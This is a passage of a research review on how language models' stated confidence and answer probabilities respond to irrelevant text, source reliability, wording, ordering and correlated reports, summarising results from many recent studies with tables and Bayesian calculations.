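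For Llama 3.1 70B in the city game, P(SUFFICIENT) averaged 14.27% before the last hint, 27.58% after a real hint and 2.97% after a placebo. Zhang and colleagues interpret the fall as a penalty for a useless turn, and as confirmation that the score tracks evidence. But the earlier clues were still in the conversation and supported the answer as well as before, so under Bayes' rule the score should not have changed. A fall of 11 points is as large an error as a rise of 11 points would be, though it is safer for a user who wants to know when to keep looking. It resembles the drop in people's confidence when they learned that a suspected child abuser managed a hardware store.

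Useless text may also make a model more likely to answer "no" to any question. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) found that adding text unrelated to an image usually made models answer "yes" less often to questions about the image. If something similar happened in the guessing games, P(SUFFICIENT) would fall after a placebo even if the model hadn't assessed the clues. This bias wouldn't explain why P(True) rose in two models. An experimenter could test for it by also asking the reverse question, whether the clues leave the answer open. After the placebo, a model that had assessed the clues would answer "yes" to the reverse question more often, while a model with a general bias would answer "no" more often to both questions.

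P(SUFFICIENT) also did not always rise after real evidence. For Qwen2.5-72B in the city game, it fell from 64.96% to 53.16% after a placebo and to 51.98% after a real hint. The fall after a real hint is hard to reconcile with the model's $\tau$ of 0.84 in the same game, which means P(SUFFICIENT) rose between most pairs of turns. The turns in the placebo test may have been unusual, or real hints may have led the model to change its guess. Averaged over the four models, P(SUFFICIENT) still separated real hints from placebos better than the other measures in both games.

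The score also depended on the form of the conversation. When the researchers replaced the questions and answers with a short summary of the same clues, accuracy changed by less than a point on average. But P(SUFFICIENT) fell from 63% to 13% for Qwen2.5-7B in the object game, and from 35% to 15% for Llama 3.1 70B. Stated confidence in the city game rose from 81% to 88% for Llama 3.1 70B and fell from 87% to 73% for the 8B version. The nearly unchanged accuracy suggests that the summaries kept most of the useful details.

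### Useless passages beside a useful one

Many systems search a collection of documents and add the results to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The results often include useless passages. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts passages into four types. Supporting passages back the correct answer, and counterfactual passages back a wrong one. Related passages share a topic with the question but don't answer it, and irrelevant passages are about something else.

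Liu and colleagues gave models a supporting passage, either alone or with two related, two irrelevant or two counterfactual passages that a language model had written for the experiment. The models stated higher confidence when the added passages were related or irrelevant. When the added passages were counterfactual, confidence stayed about the same even though the models made many more mistakes. The table shows how the added passages affected calibration for Llama 3.1 8B and for a version of it that DeepSeek trained to reason. The figures are averages over four sets of questions and three positions for the supporting passage.

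| Passages given | ECE, Llama | AUROC, Llama | ECE, DeepSeek version | AUROC, DeepSeek version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting passage alone | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| With two irrelevant passages | 0.163 | 0.549 | 0.121 | 0.606 |
| With two related passages | 0.142 | 0.580 | 0.131 | 0.598 |
| With two counterfactual passages | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.494 |

Irrelevant passages harmed Llama's calibration even more than related ones did. They raised the DeepSeek version's calibration error by only 0.013, which is small given an uncertainty of about 0.035 on most of the individual question sets. AUROC fell for both models, so their stated confidence became less useful for picking out wrong answers.

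Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra text itself gives models false certainty. A small rise in confidence could be reasonable when the added passages are related to the question, because a search that finds nothing against an answer is weak evidence for it. This reasoning doesn't apply to passages on unrelated subjects.

A similar but much weaker pattern appears in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), where DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o acted as judges and sometimes received an explanation to help them. Their average confidence rating was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.90 with a placebo explanation and 3.95 with a real one. The placebo therefore produced nearly two thirds of the rise, but the whole rise was only 0.14 points, and GPT-4o's average didn't rise with real explanations.

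Older results with answer probabilities are mixed. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave nine models medical exam questions with either a supporting document alone, a supporting document plus two irrelevant ones, or three irrelevant ones. They concluded that irrelevant documents rarely raise confidence. When the documents came before the question, adding two irrelevant documents to a supporting one had little effect. For Llama 2 70B, the probability of the chosen option on correctly answered questions was 0.54 with or without them.

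But their figures for Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 model contradict the general conclusion. With no document, the probability of its chosen option averaged 0.62 when it was right and 0.51 when it was wrong. With three irrelevant documents, the averages rose to 0.90 and 0.80. Because both rose so much, a change in which questions the model answered correctly can't explain the increase. Some of it may come from differences in the prompt, which had to introduce the documents. In PMC-LLaMA, a model trained on medical text, the same documents lowered the probability on correct answers from 0.56 to about 0.32.

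Confidence can also fall for a good reason. *URAG* (2026) added ten randomly chosen irrelevant documents to ten search results. Accuracy and certainty both dropped for most systems on two of three tasks, and neither changed much on the third, where the models already did well. If irrelevant text causes a model to make more errors, lower confidence improves its calibration even though the evidence hasn't changed. A rise in confidence is harder to justify unless the extra text makes the model more accurate.

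Useless text on its own rarely produces a confident answer in systems that can decline to answer. *I Don't Know* (2026) gave four versions of a retrieval system 30 questions with only irrelevant passages. The versions built on a GPT model answered "I don't know" 114 times out of 120, and those built on a Mistral model did so every time. These models could evidently detect that the passages didn't answer the question. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, confidence rose when the models also had a supporting passage, so the useless text increased confidence in an answer that the passage already supported.

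### Training a model to ignore useless passages

Liu and colleagues propose three rules for how a model should treat retrieved passages:

- If passages contradict each other, the model should give the answer and confidence it would have given from memory.
- If some passages are irrelevant, it should give the answer and confidence it would have given without them.
- If no passage is helpful, it should again answer from memory.

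The second rule is the placebo requirement, and the third follows from it. The first is much harder to justify. Suppose a question has two possible answers that seem equally likely, and three independent passages are each right 80% of the time. If two passages favour one answer and the third favours the other, the probability of the majority answer is 0.8. A model that went back to memory would ignore this evidence, along with any difference in reliability between the sources. People also often use retrieval because a model's memory is out of date.

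Conflicting passages can be informative even when they all disagree. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three passages name three different home planets for a character in *The Simpsons*. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B chose a wrong planet with 80% confidence. After training, it noted the conflict and reported 10%. This is a clear improvement, but if one of the passages is right and nothing distinguishes them, confidence in each planet should be about 33%. Liu and colleagues say a model facing a conflict should either express high uncertainty or answer from memory. These can lead to different confidence reports, because the model may be confident in the answer it remembers.

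To train the models, they had each one write 16 responses to every training question. In each response, the model judged every passage and the group as a whole, applied the rules, answered and stated its confidence. The researchers discarded responses with wrong judgements about the passages or no sign of applying the rules. For each question, they kept the response with the smallest squared gap between confidence and correctness, and after balancing the types of evidence they had 1,945 examples. These are the average results on four sets of questions:

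| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411 | 0.266 | 0.605 | 0.751 | about −5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 | 0.264 | 0.730 | 0.768 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek version of Llama 8B | 0.407 | 0.311 | 0.657 | 0.679 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek version of Qwen 7B | 0.437 | 0.344 | 0.654 | 0.723 | +1.7 |

The average calibration error fell by 0.109, and by 0.080 when the models received five passages instead of the three used in training. With results from a real search system, it fell by 0.19, so the benefit wasn't limited to artificial passages. Still, errors of 0.26 to 0.34 are large. Training on the answers and confidence numbers without the judgements about passages helped less and made calibration worse for both DeepSeek versions.

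These gains don't show that the models learned to ignore useless text. To locate the improvement, Liu and colleagues grouped the questions by type of evidence and replaced the original models' responses with the trained models' responses for one group at a time. They link the rule about irrelevant text to questions that have exactly one highly relevant passage. Replacing the responses to those questions reduced the calibration error by 0.020 for Qwen and 0.034 for Llama, the smallest gains of the three types. But the trained models had learned all three rules together, so the improvement on those questions may have come from the other rules. A direct test would compare the trained models' confidence in the same answer with and without the irrelevant passages.

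*CaliDist* (2026) adds distracting information to a question several times and corrects the model's original confidence score based on how stable the answer and its confidence remain. Some of the distractors contradict the model's reasoning, though, so a change of answer isn't always a sign of instability.

### The same reasoning beside unrelated text

Useless text could affect confidence indirectly by changing the answer or the reasoning behind it. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) ruled this out by holding the reasoning fixed. They took Qwen3-32B's reasoning on mathematics problems, cut off the last 64 tokens and asked the model how confident it was in the partial solution. They then asked again with passages from Shakespeare's plays in front of the problem.

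With no added text, the model gave its highest confidence score to 62.0% of the partial solutions. Adding 128 tokens of Shakespeare raised the share to 68.0%, and adding 16,000 tokens raised it to 90.4%. An earlier conversation about a different problem raised it to 78.4%. The problem and the partial solution were identical each time, so the change in confidence can't reflect better evidence.

The surrounding text also made the model less likely to check its work. When Rodionov and colleagues had it continue from the same truncated reasoning, it finished within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without Shakespeare and 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. It also used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less often. Five newer models, tested separately on olympiad problems, all reasoned for less time when a long irrelevant text came first, and their accuracy fell by 2.5 to 10 points. If confidence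 also rises in these models, it rises as accuracy falls, but the researchers didn't measure both on the same problems.

Qwen3-32B mentioned Shakespeare only briefly in its reasoning and dismissed it as irrelevant. A model can therefore label text as useless and still be affected by it. This is a problem for methods like Liu and colleagues', which rely on the model labelling useless passages before it states its confidence.

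In open models, adding text that contains no evidence can instead lower the logit of the correct answer. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, measured how added text changed the logit of the correct next word in models without post-training. For "The capital of Germany is", the sentence "Computers are useful" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, while a sentence stating the right answer raised it by 4.8. They traced part of the loss to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Preventing about ten heads per model from reading the added text recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distraction on other tasks.

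These results are compatible with rising stated confidence. A logit measures support for a particular word, and the model may write a different answer or report a number that doesn't follow the logits. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that in 172 of 200 cases, after one kind of follow-up message, the probability of the answer rose in Qwen2.5-7B but the model's stated confidence did not. The pattern varied between models, so an experiment with one measure and one model can't establish whether useless text makes models more confident in general.

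Most of the tested models are also old. The guessing games used models from 2024, and Liu and colleagues tested only models with seven or eight billion parameters. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but measured accuracy rather than confidence. They put 10,000 tokens of random pseudo-words before each question and sampled 20 answers with this text and 20 without it.

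GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of four sets of questions. Its accuracy on individual questions changed more, rising on some and falling on others. On one set of difficult science questions, the typical change was 4.9 points after correcting for random variation, and accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 12.2 points. For Mistral Large 3, the least stable model, that fall reached 53.2 points. Accuracy tended to change more on questions that a model already answered inconsistently, but the inconsistency didn't predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

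Meaningless text can thus change which answers a recent model gives while barely changing its average accuracy. Average confidence could hide changes in the same way. In the city game, P(True) rose a lot in two models and fell in a third, so the average change was modest. A placebo test of the newest models would need to measure how confidence changes on each question and correct for the variation that repeated sampling produces even without added text.

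## Does confidence respond to the quality of the evidence or to its presentation?

Two texts can support the same answer and still deserve different amounts of trust. A source's track record matters, and so does whether the source saw what it describes or only heard about it. Specific details often help because a reader can check them. The order, layout and tone of the texts should usually make no difference.

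The coin formula gives a rough estimate of how much a source's record should affect confidence. Suppose two answers seem equally likely, and a source that was right in 7 of its last 8 reports backs one of them. If every level of accuracy seemed equally likely before those 8 reports, the chance that the source's next report is right is (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), so the answer it backs should get 80%. For a source that was right in 4 of 8, the chance is 50%, so its report should leave the two answers equally likely.

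Presentation can also be weak evidence about a source when a reader knows nothing else about it, because careful people may write more formally than careless ones. The clearest experiments therefore change either the quality of the evidence or its presentation and hold the other fixed.

### True, false and accidental evidence

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on science questions, trivia and school maths problems. Each question came with a supporting text, which for the maths problems was a worked solution. The researchers compared the whole text with no text, with about half of its sentences, and with the text for a different question. In the "false" condition, GPT-4 had rewritten every sentence to make it wrong. The "mixed" condition kept the whole text and added false versions of half its sentences.

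In another condition, the text gave the right answer for a bad reason. In one text, someone at a trivia night guesses "hemoglobin" because it sounds scientific. For maths questions, the text was a faulty calculation that ended in the right number.

The table shows GPT-4o's average stated confidence, followed by its accuracy, on 200 questions of each type.

| Evidence | Science | Trivia | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
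| None | 0.925 / 0.730 | 0.915 / 0.940 | 0.924 / 0.240 |
| Whole text | 0.986 / 0.915 | 0.933 / 0.960 | 0.991 / 0.970 |
| Half of the text | 0.948 / 0.820 | 0.909 / 0.945 | 0.960 / 0.774 |
| Mixed | 0.977 / 0.905 | 0.926 / 0.955 | 0.957 / 0.960 |
| Lucky guess | 0.902 / 0.880 | 0.895 / 0.990 | 0.830 / 0.540 |
| Another question's text | 0.861 / 0.700 | 0.878 / 0.935 | 0.890 / 0.195 |
| False | 0.875 / 0.675 | 0.866 / 0.860 | 0.883 / 0.165 |

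GPT-4o was most overconfident on maths. Without evidence, it stated 0.924 confidence and was right 24% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy was slightly larger with false evidence or another question's text. The prompt allowed only a guess and a probability, so the model couldn't write out its working first. Providing the whole solution raised accuracy by 73 points and stated confidence by only 7, compared with no evidence.

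Kim and colleagues also varied how much of the text they deleted. The next table shows GPT-4o's results on maths. The accuracy figures come from the runs with stated confidence. Accuracy in the other runs was within six points of these figures.

| Share of the solution given | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Token probability | Agreement across samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.865 | 0.958 |
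| 70% | 0.935 | 0.982 | 0.856 | 0.943 |
| 50% | 0.774 | 0.960 | 0.755 | 0.875 |
| 20% | 0.585 | 0.964 | 0.599 | 0.741 |
| None | 0.240 | 0.924 | 0.354 | 0.506 |

Token probability fell almost in step with accuracy, while stated confidence hardly moved. However, with the whole solution, average token probability differed from accuracy by about 0.1. The expected calibration error (ECE) can't be smaller than that difference, yet the reported ECE is 0.03, so the averages and the errors probably come from different calculations. It is therefore safer to rely on the finding that token probability fell than on how closely it matched accuracy.

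False evidence lowered GPT-4o's stated confidence by four or five points on all three sets of questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence on maths rose from 0.74 to 0.93, even though its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. That rise offset the falls elsewhere, so the test over both models found no effect (p = 0.99). Kim and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably lose confidence when evidence contradicts them. But if GPT-3.5 Turbo adopted the wrong answer from the false solution, its higher confidence was in that answer, and a model that treats the text as reliable has some reason to be confident in it.

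The lucky guesses are more informative, because the text gives the right answer for a bad reason. Averaged over the two models, token probability was 23 points higher than with no evidence, and agreement across samples was 17 points higher. Most of both increases came from maths, and neither was quite statistically significant. Stated confidence did not clearly change. The researchers count this lack of change as a failure to notice unreliable evidence, but a worthless argument shouldn't raise confidence much, so stated confidence arguably did better than the other two measures. On maths, GPT-4o's stated confidence fell by nine points, possibly because the model noticed the faulty working.

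Text from another question lowered stated confidence, though it should have had no effect. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a third model the researchers tested, had the largest drop. Its confidence on science questions fell from 0.93 to 0.55, while its accuracy stayed at about 65%. The prompt asked for the probability that the guess was correct "based on the given evidence", so Gemini may have been reporting how well the text supported its answer. When the irrelevant text came from a different subject, the results were closer to those with no evidence.

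### Better and worse support for the same answer

In a second task, Kim and colleagues varied the quality of the evidence on science questions. They call this quality "strength", but it is closer to what Griffin and Tversky called "weight". For each question, GPT-4o wrote a better and a worse piece of evidence for the correct answer. The better one might cite a peer-reviewed study and the worse one an anonymous blog post. Other pairs contrasted specific with general statements, recent findings with texts from before the 18th century, and controlled experiments with eyewitness reports.

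For the two GPT models, better evidence significantly raised stated confidence (p = 0.015) and agreement across samples (p = 0.038), but not token probability (p = 0.758). Each test compares averages for whole sets of questions, so it uses only a few data points. The Gemini 1.5 Flash results show the size of the effects, with the better evidence first in each pair.

| Contrast | Stated confidence | Token probability | Agreement across samples | Accuracy |
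|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputable or anonymous source | 0.981 / 0.822 | 0.944 / 0.955 | 0.974 / 0.986 | 0.865 / 0.855 |
| Specific or general | 0.976 / 0.944 | 0.947 / 0.942 | 0.978 / 0.981 | 0.795 / 0.870 |
| Recent or old | 0.965 / 0.917 | 0.943 / 0.936 | 0.970 / 0.964 | 0.860 / 0.760 |
| Experiment or eyewitnesses | 0.974 / 0.933 | 0.942 / 0.955 | 0.973 / 0.982 | 0.830 / 0.785 |

Gemini's stated confidence was 16 points lower when the source was anonymous, though its accuracy was almost the same. Every text in this test contained the correct answer, so bad sources were as useful as good ones, and calibration on these questions can't show whether a model weighs sources well. Gemini's lower confidence wasn't a mistake, because it wasn't given this information.

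Specific evidence made Gemini slightly more confident and less accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that the extra detail made the answer harder to extract. Oskamp's judges showed a similar pattern with longer case histories.

The better and worse texts differ in more than quality. In one example that the researchers gave GPT-4o to imitate, a peer-reviewed study "provides detailed analysis and evidence" that certain soils come from volcanic ash. In the weaker version, a gardener's blog post "mentions" that such soils "often" do. The source, the level of detail and the certainty of the wording all change together, so any of them could have changed the models' stated confidence. The models are also old, from 2024 or earlier.

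### Hearsay

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested newer models with a much smaller change in wording. A model first read a short description (for example, the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas) and judged how likely a hypothesis was (it has rained). It then judged the same hypothesis again after reading one new sentence that either strengthened it or weakened it (such as news of a water-splashing festival nearby). Jhang introduced the new sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

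If $p_+$ is the probability after the strengthening sentence and $p_-$ the probability after the weakening one, the average movement in the right direction is

$$s = \frac{p_+ - p_-}{2}$$

Across 15 combinations of model and settings, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, new information moved the models' probabilities by an average of 16 to 29 points. In 13 of the 15, the probabilities moved significantly more, by 2.0 to 8.9 points, when the model had "learned" the information than when "someone" had said it. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b and a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. The starting probability cancels out of this comparison.

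This is better evidence that reported probabilities respond to reliability than Kim and colleagues' test, because the hypothesis stays the same. The dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability, so nobody knows how much smaller the change should have been for hearsay. But in several of the combinations, the hearsay wording also made models more likely to move the probability in the wrong direction. Doubt about an unnamed speaker should normally shrink a change in belief without reversing it, so these models weren't simply giving the same information less weight.

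Judging real sources may be harder. Jhang cites a large test by Ashkinaze and colleagues (2026) in which models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability.

### Knowing which source is better and using it

A model may identify the more reliable source but not use that information when it answers. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models for this on 500 fictional scenarios. In each, two observers disagree about a fact, such as where an object is. One was right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. In one request, the model must identify the observer with the better record. In a separate request, it must choose between the two claims.

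The researchers then swap the two records and leave everything else as it was. If observer 1 supports claim A and observer 2 supports claim B, the effect of the swap is

$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{chooses B} \mid \text{2 has the better record}) - \Pr(\text{chooses B} \mid \text{1 has the better record})$$

A model that always follows the better record scores 100 percentage points, and one that ignores the records scores 0. The table gives results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last two columns come from separate tests of how much it matters which report appears first in the text and which observation was made later in the day.

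| Model | Identified the better record (%) | Effect of swapping records | Effect of text order | Effect of time of observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | −0.2 | 99.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 1.0 | 87.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 5.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | −2.3 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | −13.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7 | 4.0 | −28.1 | 69.5 |
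| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | −43.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | −8.2 | 44.2 |

All eight models could nearly always tell which observer had the better record, but how much this affected their choices ranged from not at all to completely. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better record 99.5% of the time, yet swapping the records had no effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol reversed its choice every time the records were swapped. Zhang and colleagues got the same result for Qwen3.5-27B when they counted only the scenarios in which it had identified the better record both before and after the swap.

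Despite the near-perfect recognition scores, the models differed when both observers had equally good or equally bad records. Qwen3.5-27B never recognised that the observers were equal, and Qwen3.8-27B rarely did. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.3 recognised it at least 99% of the time, and both used the records heavily. Claude Opus 4.7 was in between, both in how often it recognised equality and in how much it used the records. Perhaps the models that neglect the records can compare them only crudely. With so few models, though, the pattern could be a coincidence.

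These results show which claim each model chose, but not how confident it was. With nothing else to separate the claims, even a slight preference for the better record would determine every choice. GPT-6 Sol could have scored 100 whether it gave the favoured claim 51%, 99% or the 80% that the coin formula suggests. A model could also score zero even if its confidence changed. If some other feature of the scenario made it 90% sure of claim A, a swap could lower that to 60% without changing its choice. To find out whether confidence follows a source's record, an experimenter would have to ask for a probability before and after the swap.

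The quality of the current evidence had a smaller effect in most models. When a photograph or log showed only part of an object's identifier instead of all of it, choices shifted by at most about 15 points.

### Statistics that can't be right

Models can also fail to use what they know about a source's numbers. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, had six models read a workplace conversation in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, for example of the share of customers a company keeps. One source sometimes described a plausible method but reported a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400. For a share of 75%, the correct width is about

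$$2 \times 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{2400}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points, nearly 60 times as wide.

The researchers measured how far this source pulled the model's estimate away from the others:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{\text{model's estimate} - \text{average of the other sources}}{\text{this source's estimate} - \text{average of the other sources}}$$

A reliance of zero means that the source did not affect the model's estimate, and one means that the estimate matched the source's figure. In one case, one analyst reported 49% and the others about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the first analyst's narrow interval suspicious but still settled on 52 to 55%, a reliance of almost 0.9 on that analyst.

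When this source disagreed with all the others, models relied on it more if it gave valid statistics than if it only described its method. Impossible statistics increased reliance about 74% as much. Yet when researchers asked the models to review the statistics in that source's message alone, every model spotted the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. The models were much worse at spotting some of the other impossible statistics, so their reliance on those may reflect a lack of knowledge.

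Asking models to check the statistics helped some of them. The instruction reduced Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on the source from 0.67 to 0.43 when the numbers were impossible, and from 0.68 to 0.63 when they were valid. The effect was clearly larger for the impossible numbers, contrary to Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that prompts produce only blanket scepticism. GPT-5.4's reliance fell by similar amounts in both cases.

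This outcome is also not a confidence report, since a model could move its estimate towards a doubtful source and still state low confidence in the result. But when the researchers asked directly which source was most credible, models chose the doubtful one 76 to 100% of the time when it gave impossible statistics, and only 7 to 36% of the time when it gave a bare figure.

### Tone and wording

Early work suggested that style had little influence. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages that disagree about questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and measured how often its answer agreed with each passage. They then had a language model edit some of the passages.

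Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective either had little effect or made a passage less successful. Adding an opening line that said which question the text addressed made it win noticeably more often. Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and neglect features that people use to judge credibility. But a language model had added the references to an existing page without any new research, so the models being tested had little reason to trust the page more because of them. Their response to the opening line is a clearer problem, because that line added no evidence.

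They also asked models to rate how convincing each passage was on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings had little relation to which passages the models' answers agreed with, so a model's explicit judgement of evidence can be a poor guide to how that evidence affects its answers.

Wording seems to matter more when a user states a false belief. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) phrased false claims such as "The capital of France is London" in 19 ways. They used only facts that the model already knew, and measured how often its answers followed the false claim instead of its memory. The analysis covers 16 open models with up to 30 billion parameters.

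Some of the differences are reasonable. Models were more likely than average to accept the claim when the user cited an authority, and less likely when the user wrote "might be" or "my brother believes". But they also accepted it more often when the user wrote in a formal tone, spoke as if to a child, or told the model to remember it, none of which is a good reason to believe it. Phrasing the claim as "Suppose London is the capital of France" also made models more likely to accept it, but they may just have been doing as the user asked.

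Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false claims less often, and so did most post-trained models. Du and colleagues recorded only yes-or-no answers, so a formal tone could also have changed confidence without changing the answer.

### Order and layout

Text order had a large effect on some of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Qwen3.5-27B favoured the last report by 43.7 points, while the observers' records had an effect of 0.7 points. InternVL3.5-14B favoured the first report by 39.4 points. Relying on the time of each observation is easier to justify, because an object may have moved since the earlier one. GPT-6 Sol's answers followed the time almost perfectly and were unaffected by the order.

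Layout is hard to test without also changing the content. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 judge possible answers to medical questions as true, false or unknown. The models worked either from memory or from an explanation built from a knowledge graph, a database that links medical concepts. With the explanations, GPT-5.5's accuracy on the answers it didn't mark unknown rose from 89.7% to 96.0%, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. It chose "unknown" 3.2% of the time, up from 2.1%.

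Ranjan and colleagues credit the structure of the evidence for the better confidence scores and the extra choices of "unknown". But the explanations also supplied medical information that the models weren't otherwise given, and the prompt told the models not to use outside knowledge. The information could account for the better scores and the instruction for the extra choices of "unknown", even if the structure had no effect.

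Zhang and colleagues separated layout from content in three Qwen models by adding one of four things to the end of each scenario: irrelevant text, a prose restatement of the relevant facts, the same facts organised by source, or the organised facts plus a general rule for weighing evidence. These are the effects for two of the models over all 500 scenarios, in percentage points, ignoring the direction of the order effect.

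| Added material | Qwen3.5-27B, swapping records | Qwen3.5-27B, text order | Qwen3.6-27B, swapping records | Qwen3.6-27B, text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 41.8 | 4.6 | 26.7 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.2 | 16.0 | 0.8 | 11.7 |
| Facts in prose | 25.6 | 6.6 | 13.6 | 3.3 |
| Facts organised by source | 25.2 | 2.1 | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| Organised facts and a rule | 64.4 | 1.7 | 65.0 | 1.4 |

Irrelevant text cut the order effect by more than half, perhaps because the last report was no longer at the very end, but it didn't make either model use the observers' records. Restating the facts did, even though they were already in the scenario. Organising the restated facts instead of writing them as prose made no significant further difference to this use, so layout mattered much less than repetition. The rule had the largest effect, which suggests that the models could use the records but didn't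 without being told how.

The third model, Qwen3.5-9B, identified the better record 86% of the time. Its choices ignored the records whatever the researchers added, including the rule.

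## Do models count copies of one report as separate evidence?

Restating facts that were already in a scenario helped two Qwen models use them. But repetition can make one report look like several. Three news articles about a merger are much stronger evidence if three reporters confirmed it separately than if all three rewrote the same press release.

### Why dependent reports add less

Suppose $k$ reports each give the true value of some quantity plus a normally distributed error. All the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of them has correlation $\rho$. The average of the reports then has an error variance of

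$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(k-1)\rho]}{k}$$

The average of $m$ independent reports has an error variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal shows how many independent reports the $k$ correlated ones are worth:

$$m = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Three reports count as three pieces of evidence if they are uncorrelated, and as one if they are perfectly correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, three reports count as 1.9 uncorrelated reports, ten count as 2.7, and no number of reports counts as more than 3.3.

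*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites this result from Clemen and Winkler (1985) and builds a yes-or-no version of the problem. A hidden state is either 0 or 1. A source forms a reading of the state, which may be wrong, and issues three reports, each of which may misstate the reading. Any one report is right 65% of the time. "Dependence" is the correlation between the correctness of one report and that of another from the same source. If the errors come mostly from the reading, the reports tend to be right or wrong together.

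At a dependence of 0.3, for example, the reading is right with probability $a = 0.749$ and each report misstates it with probability $e = 0.199$. The chance that all three reports are "1" is

$$a(1-e)^3 + (1-a)e^3 = 0.387$$

if the state is 1, and

$$(1-a)(1-e)^3 + a\,e^3 = 0.135$$

if the state is 0. If both states seemed equally likely beforehand, the exact posterior for 1 is 0.387/(0.387 + 0.135), or 0.741. It would be 0.865 if the three errors were independent, 0.688 at a dependence of 0.6, and 0.65 if the second and third reports were copies of the first.

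Further reports from the same source soon add almost no evidence. At a dependence of 0.3, even a thousand agreeing reports couldn't raise the probability above 0.749, because they could only establish the source's reading. If two reports from the same source favour 1 and one favours 0, together they provide exactly as much evidence as one report for 1, at any dependence below 1.

People often treat dependent reports as independent, which economists call correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats an AI system's advice as independent of her own opinion, although the two rest partly on the same information. If the errors in two equally good opinions have a correlation of 0.5, the opinions are worth 1.33 independent ones, but she counts them as two. The paper cites several experiments as evidence that people do this, including Eyster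 and Weizsäcker (2010) and Enke and Zimmermann (2019). Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) describe a related error they call the illusion of consensus, in which people fail to distinguish true agreement among sources from false agreement. In the example above, someone who ignored dependence completely would answer 0.865 whether the three reports were independent or copies.

### Reported probabilities with known dependence

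Shao and colleagues gave models 2,976 such problems, 744 at each of four levels of dependence. Each problem had two sources that gave three reports apiece, and a prior probability of 25%, 50% or 75% that the state was 1. The prompt explained how the reports arose, gave all the relevant probabilities and showed which source each report came from. The models replied with a probability, so this experiment measures stated confidence directly.

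Four models gave answers for every world under each of four prompts. One prompt listed the reports in order of arrival, and another grouped them by source. A third added an instruction to count each source once, and the fourth added a general note about avoiding both overcounting and undercounting.

With the plain list, Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact posterior in 2,974 worlds and GPT-6.1 Sol in 2,975. The two smaller models did much worse. Shao and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave an agreeing source, measured in independent reports. The table converts those estimates into probabilities for three agreeing reports and an even prior.

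| Dependence | Exact posterior | Dependence ignored | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.92 | not reported |
| 0.3 | 0.741 | 0.865 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.688 | 0.865 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.865 | 0.86 | not reported |

The estimates for Haiku and Luna are rough because their answers didn't fit the researchers' formula closely. Luna mostly ignored the reports, and just over half of its answers repeated the prior. Haiku was too confident at every level of dependence, even when the reports were independent, so double counting can't explain all of its overconfidence. The estimated weight it gave three agreeing reports fell by a quarter between no dependence and full dependence, when it should have fallen by two thirds. Haiku therefore seems both to overreact to evidence in general and to discount dependent reports too little.

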